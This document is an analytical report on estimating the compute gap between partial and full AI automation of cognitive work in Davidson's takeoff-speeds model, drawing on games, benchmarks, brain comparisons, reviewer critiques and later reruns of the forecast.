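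Top chess players draw many of their games, which Silver and colleagues point out compresses chess ratings compared with Go or shogi. Two strong programs can be close in Elo even if one evaluates positions much better, because the weaker one can often hold a draw. A smaller Elo gain per doubling of computing near the top of chess may therefore come from the rules and scoring, even if extra computing still improves how well the program evaluates positions.

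## Does progress within one game say anything about progress across all work?

Even a perfect measurement of AI's progress in Go would describe only one game. Some cognitive work may be far harder for AI than the rest. If so, the distance from weak to strong performance at a single task could be a small part of the gap from partial to full automation.

### A landscape and a flood

In *When will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec compares the growth of computing power to a flood. *AI: The Great Flood*, a web page about the metaphor, quotes his description of a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. Computers start at the bottom, while people live on the peaks because human abilities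 are strongest in areas that have long mattered for survival.

Davidson uses the same picture in his *Takeoff speeds report*. The area of each piece of land is what people earned from that task in 2020. We can take its height to be the effective compute, in OOMs, that it takes to train an AI that can readily do the task. The effective FLOP gap is then how far the water must rise after it has covered 20% of the land:

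gap = height of the summit − height of the water when it covers 20% of the land

Davidson credits David Schneider-Joseph with the idea of using the landscape. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unsigned review of Davidson's draft, recommends the same picture and cites the page of a book that illustrates it. Schneider-Joseph probably wrote the review.

### The reviewer's objection

The reviewer regarded the use of evidence from Go as a category error. Davidson wants to know how much harder some tasks are to automate than others, but Go shows only how much AI improves while mastering a single task. The reviewer thought this could make the estimate too high or too low.

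The estimate from Go could be too large because the full range of skill includes amateurs who could never make a living from the game, and who may be weak mainly because they lack practice or motivation. Davidson's second estimate for Go partly deals with this by starting just below the weakest professionals. The range may also end too high, because it extends to the world champion, while AGI only has to match human professionals.

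More seriously, the estimate could be much too small. AI had crossed the whole range of human ability in some fields before it entered that range in others. For example, programs reached the level of an untrained person at labelling photographs about 15 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. A forecaster who measured only how long AI took to cross the human range in each field would miss those 15 years.

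Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we can't judge an AI's general ability from one skill, though people often judge each other this way with some success. Doing well on IQ tests may go with a broader set of abilities in humans, but that doesn't show the same is true of AI. In their example, a driverless car couldn't make a legal chess move even if its camera could see the board, and the best chess program couldn't find its way to city hall.

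In his published report, Davidson accepts much of the objection and treats progress within any single domain as a low-end estimate of the gap. His figures are about 1 OOM for Go and 4 for language models. He concludes that the gap is probably more than 4 OOMs, with 5 as a very tentative best guess. His estimate is higher than either figure because he allows for the reviewer's point.

The reviewer thought that new tricks, such as getting a model to reason step by step, might take AI "over the finish line" within a few years, in a way that Davidson's model couldn't represent. But if a model like Davidson's did apply, the reviewer expected a slower takeoff than it predicted, because the gap was probably larger than Davidson thought.

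### An example with three domains

Some invented numbers show how much the differences in height can matter. Suppose all paid cognitive work falls into three domains, office writing, engineering and repairs, and each earns a third of the pay. In each domain, AI needs ten times as much effective compute to do all of the work as to start on it, so each is 1 OOM wide. The tasks within a domain are spread evenly over that OOM. But the domains start at different heights:

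- Office writing runs from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ effective FLOP.
- Engineering runs from 10²⁸ to 10²⁹.
- Repairs run from 10³¹ to 10³².

Writing makes up 33% of the work, so the water covers 20% of the land when it is 60% of the way through writing, at a height of 26.6. It covers all the land at 32, so the gap is 5.4 OOMs, although no domain spans more than 1 OOM. Nearly all of the gap comes from the 5 OOMs between the start of writing and the start of repairs.

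The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Height at 20% | Height at 100% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 26.6 | 32 | 5.4 OOMs |
| Each domain is half as wide | 26.3 | 31.5 | 5.2 OOMs |
| Each domain is twice as wide | 27.2 | 33 | 5.8 OOMs |
| All domains start at 26 | 26.2 | 27 | 0.8 OOMs |
| Writing earns 10% of the pay, engineering 60% and repairs 30% | 28.2 | 32 | 3.8 OOMs |

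Widening every domain from half an OOM to 2 OOMs adds only 0.6 OOMs to the gap. So if domains differ this much in height, even a very accurate measurement of the climb in Go would barely improve our estimate of the gap. But if they all start at the same height, the gap is close to the width of one domain.

The last row also shows a problem with treating the climb in one game as a lower bound on the gap. When writing earns only 10% of the pay, AI automates all of it before reaching the 20% mark, so writing's width adds nothing to the gap. The same could easily be true of Go. Go's width would then be a useful low-end estimate only if the domains above the 20% mark are at least as wide, which nobody has measured.

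### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Davidson also considered AI that does more than one thing, comparing the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 100 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and Davidson estimates that better software made each FLOP about three times as useful. Together, these make a factor of 300, or about 2.5 OOMs.

Anyone who had used both models could form an impression of how much difference those 2.5 OOMs made, and Davidson thought it was large. His "extremely rough sense" was that, once AI could readily do 20% of language-based tasks, it would need about two more improvements of that size to do all of them. That is 5 OOMs, which he lowered to 4 because developers had since learned from Chinchilla how to use training compute more efficiently.

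The reviewer's objection applies less to this comparison than to Go, because much of paid thinking involves language and Davidson doesn't think the full range of cognitive tasks is much broader. But it is hard to say how reliable his impression is, because both models were well below the 20% mark and he had to imagine the effect of the same step on far more capable systems. He also worries that people may find it harder to notice differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves.

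Test scores give only a rough idea of the gap between partial and full automation. In the papers Davidson looked at, increasing training compute by 2 OOMs raised scores on large collections of tests by roughly 10 to 40%. If those are percentage points and progress is steady, going from 20% to 100% would take between 4 and 16 OOMs. Scoring 20% on a test also isn't the same as being able to do 20% of paid work.

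### Benchmarks that fall at different times

To compare heights directly, Davidson needed a set of tasks with an estimate of the compute each one requires. He found such a set in Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI had tested eight models of different sizes, including GPT-3, on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Finnveden grouped the results into 11 categories, such as translation, arithmetic and common sense, and rescaled the scores so that 0% meant random guessing and 100% was roughly the best possible result.

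He then plotted the scores in each category against the model's skill at predicting the next piece of text, because earlier research had shown how that skill improves with model size and data. He extended the trends to estimate how much compute future models would need to master each category. He used straight lines and also S-shaped curves, because scores have to level off as they approach 100%.

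Davidson looked at when each category would pass 90%. With straight lines, the first category passed about 4 OOMs before the last, and with S-curves about 5. Davidson then made three adjustments:

1. Leaving out text completion, which is very similar to what GPT models learn in training, brings the spread down to about 4 OOMs.
2. Using compute as efficiently as Chinchilla brings it down to about 3.
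3. Real work is more varied than language tests, so he adds 2, for a best guess of about 5.

The last adjustment is a guess, but there is a good reason for it. Finnveden was surprised by how similarly most categories improved, and attributed this partly to the way researchers choose benchmarks. A test is useful to them only if it is neither trivial nor impossible for current models. Some researchers also remove every question that an existing model can answer. This selection removes much of the variation in difficulty that Davidson was trying to measure.

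Both sets of curves also leave out ANLI, the category in which GPT-3 did worst. The task is to judge whether a statement agrees with a short description. People wrote the questions in three rounds, each time trying to fool a model trained on the questions from earlier rounds. GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on ANLI. Including it would probably have widened the spread, but it is hard to say by how much.

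Finnveden's forecasts have held up fairly well on average. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), he added results from PaLM, a much larger model from Google. Its average score was on trend, although Finnveden thought it should have been somewhat higher because software had presumably improved since GPT-3. Scores for common sense and reading were on trend, while those for text completion, question answering and pronoun reference were below trend. Scores on ANLI improved impressively. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) was also about on trend, though published results were available for only four of the benchmarks.

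However, Davidson needs the distance between the first category and the last, and an accurate average doesn't help much with that. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports that average performance is moderately predictable from compute, but individual tasks are less so. The distance depends on the two most extreme categories, so it is probably much less certain than the average. The 90% threshold also matters. Later versions of the curves put an average score of 90% about 1 OOM away and 95% about 3 OOMs away, so a slightly stricter definition of success added about 2 OOMs.

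By 2022 many of these benchmarks were close to solved, and Finnveden expected newer and harder ones to be more informative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that could help connect the old tests with the new by combining results from many benchmarks to put them on one scale. A forecaster could then compare the difficulty of an easy test from 2020 with that of a hard one from years later. This works best if a model that improves on one test tends to improve on the others. The method doesn't rely on assumptions about training compute, so the forecaster would still have to convert distances on the scale into OOMs.

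Finnveden expected that a model capable of the highest scores on his benchmarks would automate routine tasks in customer service and research assistance, but probably not most of the economy. His tests didn't cover long-term planning or coming up with new scientific ideas.

### AlphaStar and GPT-1

Davidson's other comparison uses two neural networks of about the same size. AlphaStar, the *StarCraft II* program, has 139 million parameters, and GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, has 117 million. GPT-1 took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and AlphaStar about 2 × 10²³, which is 20,000 times as much, or a little over 4 OOMs.

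AlphaStar learned largely through reinforcement learning, by trying things and adjusting to the results. GPT-1 could learn something from every word of its training text, but a StarCraft player may wait a long time to find out whether a decision was good, and even then the result depends on many other decisions. AlphaStar also had to train against a league of opponents. Davidson believes that reinforcement learning usually takes several orders of magnitude more compute than training a language model of the same size, though he hadn't checked this systematically.

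If AI needs reinforcement learning for some kinds of work and not for others, the gap should be more than 4 OOMs. The reviewer thought it could be more than 8. Language tasks might differ by more than 4 OOMs among themselves, and so might tasks that need reinforcement learning. If the easiest task that needs reinforcement learning is also more than 4 OOMs above the easiest language task, then the hardest is more than 8 OOMs above that language task. The reviewer added that this matters only if all of these tasks have economic value.

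Horizon length, a related idea from Cotra's report, could produce differences of a similar size. It is the average amount of experience needed to determine whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. Suppose one task gives useful feedback after ten seconds and another after a month. A month is about 260,000 times as long, so if training compute grows in proportion, the second task needs over 5 OOMs more compute. Davidson gave this argument little weight, because it isn't clear that horizon length is a useful concept or that it would differ much between early AI and AGI.

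A more basic problem with comparing AlphaStar and GPT-1 is that they weren't equally good at their jobs. Height on the landscape is the compute it takes to do a job *well enough*. AlphaStar could beat strong professionals, while GPT-1 was nowhere near replacing a professional writer. A language model at AlphaStar's level would have taken far more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the difference between the two domains could be much smaller than 4 OOMs. Developers can also train a model on text before using reinforcement learning, which may avoid much of the compute needed to learn by trial and error from scratch.

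### Human differences and the order of automation

Differences between people may be more useful for estimating how high a domain is than how wide it is. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that AI will tend to automate work earlier if people differ more in how well they do it. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find hard, such as long multiplication, are easy for computers, while things people find easy, such as recognising cats in photographs, are hard for computers.

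Erdil's explanation starts with natural selection, which has had a very long time to improve skills such as vision and movement. Animals that were bad at them left fewer descendants, so human brains are now extremely good at these skills and AI has a lot to match. Selection has also made people similar in the traits it has long acted on. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others for genetic reasons. Mathematics is too recent for selection to have done much, so Erdil expects AI to have less to catch up on there.

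Erdil thinks people get the order wrong because they judge a skill's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. By that measure, chess looks hard because a grandmaster is so much better than an ordinary player, and walking looks easy because nearly everyone does it well.

The comparison has to be between people with equal training. Otherwise, a large difference may only show that some of them have practised more. Erdil also considers how much training data AI developers can get, and predicts that the following kinds of work will be automated relatively early:

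- the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- writing novels, composing music and making digital art
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely, though AI may mostly assist managers rather than replace them

The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons is automated later because it depends on perception and dexterity. Davidson counts a plumber's decisions as cognitive work, so the cognitive work that is hardest to automate could be in jobs that people rarely think of as intellectually demanding.

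Erdil's argument also weakens the evidence from games. Chess and Go are recent inventions, and people differ enormously in how well they play them, so they should be among the first tasks that AI masters. Their records would then come from the tasks that are easier for AI and provide little evidence about the hardest ones.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applies these ideas to about 19,000 tasks in a US government database of occupations. Three AI models scored each task on how much people differ at it, how much training data exists, how much it depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and how large an advantage the brain's methods have over AI's. Management, science and engineering came out as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed.

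This matches Erdil's order but doesn't test it independently, because Schaal asked AI models to apply Erdil's four criteria. The result mainly shows what the theory implies for a long list of jobs. Schaal acknowledges that examples in the instructions may have influenced the scores. One model gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its title.

A more general criticism is that nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that AI researchers notice only the tasks that interest them. They overlook many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving these out makes it look as if whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. The essay adds that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until it improved suddenly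 in about 2012, using ideas mostly from the 1980s.

This is a good reason to be cautious about Erdil's order, which Erdil also calls speculative. It weakens the reviewer's objection less, because that objection holds as long as some valuable tasks are much harder for AI than others, whatever the reason, even if the landscape doesn't have the shape Moravec gave it.

### When games would be informative

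Games would be a good guide to the gap between partial and full automation if most kinds of work were about equally hard for AI. This could happen if developers relied on one general system whose abilities all improved together. Finnveden found that performance on most language tasks improved at similar rates, which is some evidence for this, but the tests covered only language and researchers had chosen them to be similarly difficult.

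It could also happen if different jobs need mostly the same skills. Davidson describes a toy economy with 100 basic tasks, where each job consists of 90 of them. Firms can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of those 90, because dividing the work between people and machines is too awkward. If AI masters the basic tasks in random order, it can do 80 of a typical job's 90 tasks after mastering about 89 of the 100. Almost every job then goes from no automation to full automation while AI learns the last 11. The gap is small if those 11 tasks need only a little more compute than the others, but it could be large if they include the peaks.

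If heights do differ, games could still supply the widths. In the three-domain example, someone who knows where each domain starts needs only the widths to work out the gap. Go could provide them only if ordinary work were about as wide as Go. The evidence for this is poor, because even among board games the measured gain from each doubling of compute varies several-fold. Finnveden also found that arithmetic and unscrambling words hardly improved at first and then improved very quickly, which suggests that some domains are much narrower than others.

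Width is more directly useful for a single occupation. A radiologist may care more about how long AI will take to go from the level of a weak radiologist to that of the best one than about when AI will be able to do all work. Game records measure the same kind of progress, though medicine and Go may differ a lot.

AI research is the most important case of this kind, since AI that can do it would speed up everything else. The reviewer gave several reasons to expect its early automation. Much of the work is programming, where a computer can often check the answer, benchmarks make progress fairly easy to measure, and robots are hardly needed. But the work also takes deep understanding and creativity. The reviewer thought AI able to do all software research would be much easier to build than AI able to do all work. For a forecast of AI research alone, the landscape is smaller and probably flatter,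 so the range from a mediocre to an excellent researcher would make up more of the gap.

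## How are the estimates combined, and how much does the forecast depend on them?

Davidson needed a single figure for the gap to run a forecast, but his evidence suggested anything from half an OOM to eight or more. His *Takeoff speeds report* lists eight considerations and gives each a tentative conclusion and a weight from 1 to 5.

| Consideration | Conclusion about the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
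| Computing needed to train AGI | A low requirement caps it | 5 |
| Abilities of AI in 2022 | Limits how early it can start | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Differences between domains | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5, 8 plausible | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | Best guess 3 OOMs, 1 plausible | 2 |
| Brain size among people | Best guess 2 to 3 OOMs, 0.5 plausible | 3 |
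| Practical barriers to partial automation | Smaller | 4 |

His overall best guess is about 4 OOMs, though he wouldn't be surprised by 1 or 8.

### Evidence that uses neither people nor games

An upper limit on the gap gets the most weight. Davidson's median guess was that AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 software. This is Cotra's median for AI that transforms the economy, plus one OOM because AGI is probably harder. The largest training run so far had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was far from the 20% mark, so the gap had to be smaller than the 11.5 OOMs between that run and AGI.

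The limits of AI in 2022 lower the upper bound on the gap further. Davidson thought that even a 300-fold scale-up, to 10²⁷ FLOP, wouldn't be enough for 20% of cognitive tasks, which leaves a gap of at most 9 OOMs. The *Takeoff speeds report* also makes a rough calculation from market figures. The value that AI added to the economy seemed to double about every two years, and the largest training runs grew by about 1 OOM in the same time. If AI could already have added $500 billion a year, or about 1% of cognitive tasks, reaching 20% would take a little over four doublings. That would put the 20% mark above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the gap under about 7.5 OOMs. Davidson didn't know how reliable the market figures were.

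Horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has helped an AI, raises the estimate. If the first useful AI needed one second and AGI needed a year, that difference alone would make the gap 7.5 OOMs. Davidson expected a smaller difference and settled on more than 5 OOMs, which he calls "extremely tentative".

Practical barriers lower the estimate of the gap, because AI may have to be capable of nearly a whole job before firms can readily hand over any of it. Davidson cites a 2018 finding by Erik Brynjolfsson that most occupations include some tasks machine learning could do, but few consist entirely of them, and that firms usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. He gives this consideration a weight of 4 but no numerical estimate of the gap.

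The reviewer of Davidson's draft doubted that a smaller gap is a good stand-in for slow adoption. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer agrees that both would shorten takeoff but points out that events could unfold very differently. In some of Davidson's scenarios, AI improves its own software at an ever-increasing rate, which requires the delay between inventing something and using it to shrink towards zero. The reviewer wanted Davidson either to argue that this delay would shrink or to include such delays in the model.

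### Recomputing the 4 OOMs

Davidson says that his best guess was partly informed by a weighted average from an adjusted version of the table. The adjustments aren't in the table itself, but the published figures come out close to his answer. Five of the eight rows include an estimate in OOMs. Using 5 for horizon length and 2.5 for brain size among people, the average is:

(2 × 5 + 4 × 5 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2.5) ÷ 14 = 4.2 OOMs

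Practical barriers would lower this. If they counted as evidence for a 1-OOM gap, with their weight of 4, the average would be 3.5.

The same sum shows how much each analogy matters. Without the two brain-size rows, the average rises to 5, so comparisons with human and animal brains lower the estimate by a little under 1 OOM. Go has almost no effect. Davidson derived an estimate of about 1 OOM from it, but the best guess for its row is 5 because of language models and his allowance for differences between domains. If Go had given 3 OOMs instead, the table would probably look the same. Large corrections to the brain evidence also have little effect, since raising the estimate from human brain size by a full OOM adds only 0.2 to the average.

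The assumed training requirement matters more. If AGI takes only 10³⁰ FLOP, Davidson's best guess for the gap falls to 2 or 3 OOMs, because that leaves little room between the AI of 2022 and AGI. If it takes 10³⁸ or more, his best guess rises to 5 or 6, because a requirement that high suggests some tasks need very long-horizon training, while he still expected short-horizon training to produce a lot of economic value.

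### Averages and lower bounds

The reviewer objected to any averaging of the estimates. If one person knows that a building is taller than 10 metres and another knows that it is taller than 50, then it is taller than 50 metres, and the average of 30 is meaningless. Several rows of Davidson's table are lower bounds like these, including the brain comparisons, which ignore AI's uneven strengths. The reviewer would therefore take roughly the largest bound and leave out most of the evidence from progress within one domain.

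The table below applies both methods. The last column is the gap minus one OOM, divided by 0.4 OOMs a year, as in Davidson's toy model.

| Method | Gap | Years in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of five rows | 4.2 OOMs | 8 |
| The same, with practical barriers as 1 OOM | 3.5 OOMs | 6 |
| Brain-size rows only | 2.7 OOMs | 4 |
| Largest best guess, treated as a lower bound | At least 5 OOMs | At least 10 |
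| The same, if trial-and-error learning adds to the differences among language tasks | More than 8 OOMs | More than 18 |

The reviewer's logic is right, but Davidson's figures are too uncertain to treat as strict bounds. For example, he guessed 2 of the 5 OOMs for differences between domains. Taking the largest of several uncertain figures also tends to produce an overestimate. If five estimates of the same quantity each had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 OOM, the largest would be about 1.2 OOMs too high on average. Practical barriers could also make the true gap smaller than the benchmark comparison implies. A reasonable compromise would be to give the brain-size rows very little weight, which puts the estimate nearer 5 than 4.

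### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, repeats the same steps for each short period. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts this into the share of tasks that AI can perform. Under his best guesses, 10³² effective FLOP corresponds to 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ to 100%. AI then takes over those tasks in the economy and in research on chips and software, provided there are enough chips to run it. The extra output and research raise spending, chip performance and software efficiency, and the next period starts from these higher levels.

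Investment also jumps when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, a point that Davidson calls "wake up". From then on, the share of the world's computing that goes into the largest training run roughly triples every year until it reaches a cap, and spending on research grows faster too.

Davidson estimates the benefit of partial automation by asking what happens to the people it frees. If AI does half the tasks, everyone can work on the other half, which doubles output as long as AI keeps up. AI can also do far more of its own half than people ever did, but the unautomated tasks limit how much this helps. If AI does a fraction *x* of the tasks, his best guess is that output rises by a factor between:

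1 ÷ (1 − *x*) and 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)³

This is a factor of 1.25 to 2 at 20% automation, 2 to 8 at 50%, and 4 to 64 at 75%. The same reasoning applies to research, so most of the acceleration comes late in the transition from partial to full automation.

| Version | Gap | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, human investment only | 4 OOMs | 8 years |
| Full model without AI automation | 4 OOMs | 12 years |
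| Full model with best guesses | 4 OOMs | 5 years |
| Median of the simulations | 3.3 OOMs | 3 years |

The second figure is higher because the full model includes delays and bottlenecks that the toy version leaves out. Adding automation then makes crossing the gap from partial to full automation about two and a half times as fast.

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. Some combinations contradict what people could already see. If AGI takes 10³⁰ FLOP and the gap is 8 OOMs, for example, developers would have passed the 20% mark at 10²² FLOP, long before 2023. Davidson redrew most of the inputs whenever a combination implied that AI could readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This removed many of the large gaps and lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, which shortens takeoff to about four years. The other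 year of the reduction comes from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than work in general. AI may then be doing 40% of the research by the time it can do 20% of everything.

Takeoff times varied widely around the median, with one run in ten taking less than ten months and one in ten taking more than 12 years. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff time fell to 1.7 years. He found that the training requirement affects takeoff time more than any other input, followed by the gap. After adjusting by eye for what the model leaves out, he kept his median at three years but widened the range, with a 10% chance that takeoff takes less than four months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 20 years.

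### Why a smaller gap can delay full automation

A smaller gap makes takeoff faster, but in this model it also makes full automation arrive later, because Davidson fixes the requirement for AGI and measures the gap backwards from there. With AGI at 10³⁶ FLOP, a 4-OOM gap puts the 20% mark at 10³², while a 2-OOM gap puts it at 10³⁴. With the narrower gap, developers have to cover another two OOMs before AI helps much with research, although they cross the remaining distance quickly. Davidson concludes that for AGI to arrive after 2060, there would probably have to be both a very high training requirement and a narrow gap.

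A critic who examined the code found that this result depends partly on where the model places the easier tasks. Davidson chose the requirements for 20% and 100% automation, and a formula fills in the others. The formula puts the 5% requirement below the AGI requirement by 9.5/7, or about 1.36, times the gap.

Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks are harder than Davidson thought and raises the AGI requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP. To keep the 20% mark at 10³², the gap has to grow from 4 OOMs to 7. The 5% mark then moves from 9.5/7 × 4 = 5.4 OOMs below AGI to 9.5 OOMs below it, or from about 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵ FLOP. The compute required for easy tasks therefore falls by more than a factor of ten, and "wake up" comes about two and a half years sooner, even though the forecaster's view of easy tasks hasn't changed. Davidson argues that if tasks are close together above the 20%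 mark, they are probably close together below it too. This is plausible, but his evidence hardly tests it.

The critic also objects more generally that the rule holds only if everything else stays the same. Whatever makes the gap wide might also make half-automated research less productive. If the unautomated tasks are a tighter bottleneck, 50% automation might multiply research productivity by at most 3.5 instead of 8. The critic combined a bottleneck like this with a 7-OOM gap, ruled out any trade between training and thinking time, and got both a slower takeoff and a later date for AGI. The link between a wide gap and early AGI therefore follows from the model, but whether it holds in practice depends on why the gap is wide.

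Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who expected AGI much sooner, suggested different inputs. He put the training requirement at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and reduced the gap to 2 OOMs, because he thought a smaller requirement probably meant a smaller gap. He also doubled the return on software research, which he thought fitted the evidence better. With these inputs, AI does 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress begins in mid-2028. The early date comes from his other changes, since the smaller gap alone would have delayed it in this model.

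### What later models kept

Epoch AI, which programmed the Full Takeoff Model, published its own economic model, *GATE*, in 2025. *GATE* keeps Davidson's central idea that effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can do. It also keeps a fixed list of tasks in a single order from easy to hard. Epoch AI acknowledges that this leaves out new kinds of work and differences between kinds of tasks, such as manual and cognitive ones.

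Davidson set growth rates for spending by hand and calls those assumptions "hacky". *GATE* instead has an imaginary planner divide the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to make people as well off as possible over time, so investment responds to what AI is expected to earn. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how much computing power automation requires, which tends to reduce early investment.

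*GATE* also makes the upper end of the gap less rigid. An AI can do a task that is too hard for its training by using more computing each time it runs:

extra running cost = (training compute the task needs ÷ compute of the largest run)^*m*

If *m* is 1, a task that calls for a training run ten times as large takes ten times as much computation to perform, up to a limit beyond which the task is impossible. Davidson built a similar option into his model. He thought it could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, and including it brings his best-guess forecast forward by about five years. The draft had this option off, and the reviewer wanted it on. Its effect on the gap is less clear. It could remove most of a 4-OOM gap if longer thinking helps only with the hardest tasks, but the gap would stay the same if longer thinking helps equally with the first 20% of tasks,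 because the training requirements at both ends would fall by the same amount.

With its median settings, Epoch AI's model reaches full automation in 2034. The later AI Futures Model no longer uses the gap to set its training requirement and relies on trends in coding tasks.

### Reruns with newer inputs

The reviewer suggested testing Davidson's model by starting it in 2012 and checking its predictions against the next ten years. Events since 2023 have tested it in a different way. Davidson's best guesses put full automation in about 2040, while reruns with updated inputs put it in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

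A rerun from 2025 shows where the difference comes from. It made two changes:

- Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. This alone moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034.
- AI in 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implies that AGI takes 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. This alone moves it to 2032.

Together, the estimates give a forecast of late 2028. The 2.5% is a guess within a range of 1 to 10%, loosely based on tests of how well AI does research engineering.

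The rerun kept the gap from Davidson's curve, which has about 2 OOMs between automating 1% and 20% of tasks and 4 more between 20% and 100%. It placed the AI of 2024 on this curve, at roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP, and counted up from there to find the requirement for AGI. A wider gap therefore delays AGI in the rerun, whereas it brings full automation forward when the AGI requirement is fixed. The rerun's slow case, which also assumes slower growth in computing, widens the distance from 1% to 100% to 8 OOMs and reaches full automation in about 2036.

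### Errors about speed and errors about the gap

Most of what forecasters have learned since 2023 is about how fast AI will cross the gap. In Davidson's toy model, AI crosses it at an average of 0.5 OOMs a year. Epoch AI's newer estimates for computing and software sum to 1.2 OOMs a year if software efficiency triples annually, and 1.7 if it grows tenfold. These totals exclude any further acceleration from AI doing research.

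| Gap | At 0.5 OOMs a year | At 1.2 | At 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 4 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 4 OOMs | 8 years | 3.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 8 OOMs | 16 years | 6.7 years | 4.7 years |

At the newer speeds, even the top of Davidson's range takes less time to cross than his best guess did in 2023. For takeoff to last eight years without help from AI, the gap would have to be about 10 to 14 OOMs. If shortages of chips or money slow computing growth, crossing the gap will take longer than these estimates. But the estimates are still a reason to doubt the original speed, whatever the size of the gap.

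The two kinds of error aren't fully separate, because both are measured in effective compute. Davidson's 2.5 OOMs for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 assumed a threefold gain from software. If software was improving tenfold a year, the step was nearer 3 OOMs. He expected two such steps between 20% and 100% of language tasks, so that gap would grow from 5 OOMs to 6. Faster software progress therefore widens the gap but also speeds up the crossing, and the effects partly cancel.

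The gain from a better algorithm can also grow with the size of the training run, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. By the reviewer's figures, this would add another 0.7 OOMs of effective compute as raw compute grows by 4 OOMs.

To measure the gap, forecasters would need to know what share of work AI can readily do at two different levels of effective compute, and they might be able to do this before AGI. On Davidson's curve, the 10% and 20% marks are 0.9 OOMs apart if the gap is 4 OOMs, and 1.7 OOMs apart if it is 8. At current speeds, AI would go from 10% to 20% in six to nine months in the first case and in 12 to 17 months in the second. This early estimate depends on the curve's shape, which Davidson chose partly for convenience. He expected the stretch from 1% to 20% to be at least about as wide as the one from 20% to 100%, but the formula makes it only about half as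 wide.

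## What happens when AI progress is counted in human standard deviations?

Davidson's gap ends when AI can do all cognitive work. The share of tasks AI can do can't rise above 100%, so it can't measure progress after that point. Some forecasters who expect AI to get there soon also want to know how it will improve afterwards, so they measure it against the range of human ability, usually in standard deviations (SDs). They estimate how much effective compute AI needs to go from the level of an ordinary professional to that of the best one, then extend the scale past the best person.

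### How many SDs an OOM buys

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute moves an AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) within a profession. He assumes that each OOM also gives developers three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. He expects about 6 OOMs of progress in the first year after AI takes over AI research. At 1.2 SDs each, they would add 7.2 SDs and leave AI about 6 SDs above the best human researchers. He says that 1.2 sounds too precise and that he means "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

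The estimate relies mainly on tests that both people and AI have taken. Greenblatt compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 by taking each model's percentile among human test takers and converting it to SDs on a normal curve. GPT-4 was ahead by 1.2 SDs on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and by 1.0 and 1.4 SDs on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, an exam for graduate study. It led by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, which American school leavers take, and by 1.9 SDs on a calculus exam. These five results average 1.2 SDs. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs more, so the average gain is 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. GPT-4 scored close to full marks on at least one exam, so these results may understate its lead.

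OpenAI's later reasoning models give a similar result. Performance on the programming contest website Codeforces and the AIME, a mathematics competition, improved by about 1 SD from o1-preview to o1 and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large. But he is counting only reinforcement learning compute. If this was a small part of total training compute, multiplying it by ten raised the total by much less than an OOM, so the gain per OOM of total compute was larger than 1 SD.

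The relationship between brain size and IQ gives a higher figure, 2 to 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude. Greenblatt gives it little weight, though it raises his estimate somewhat.

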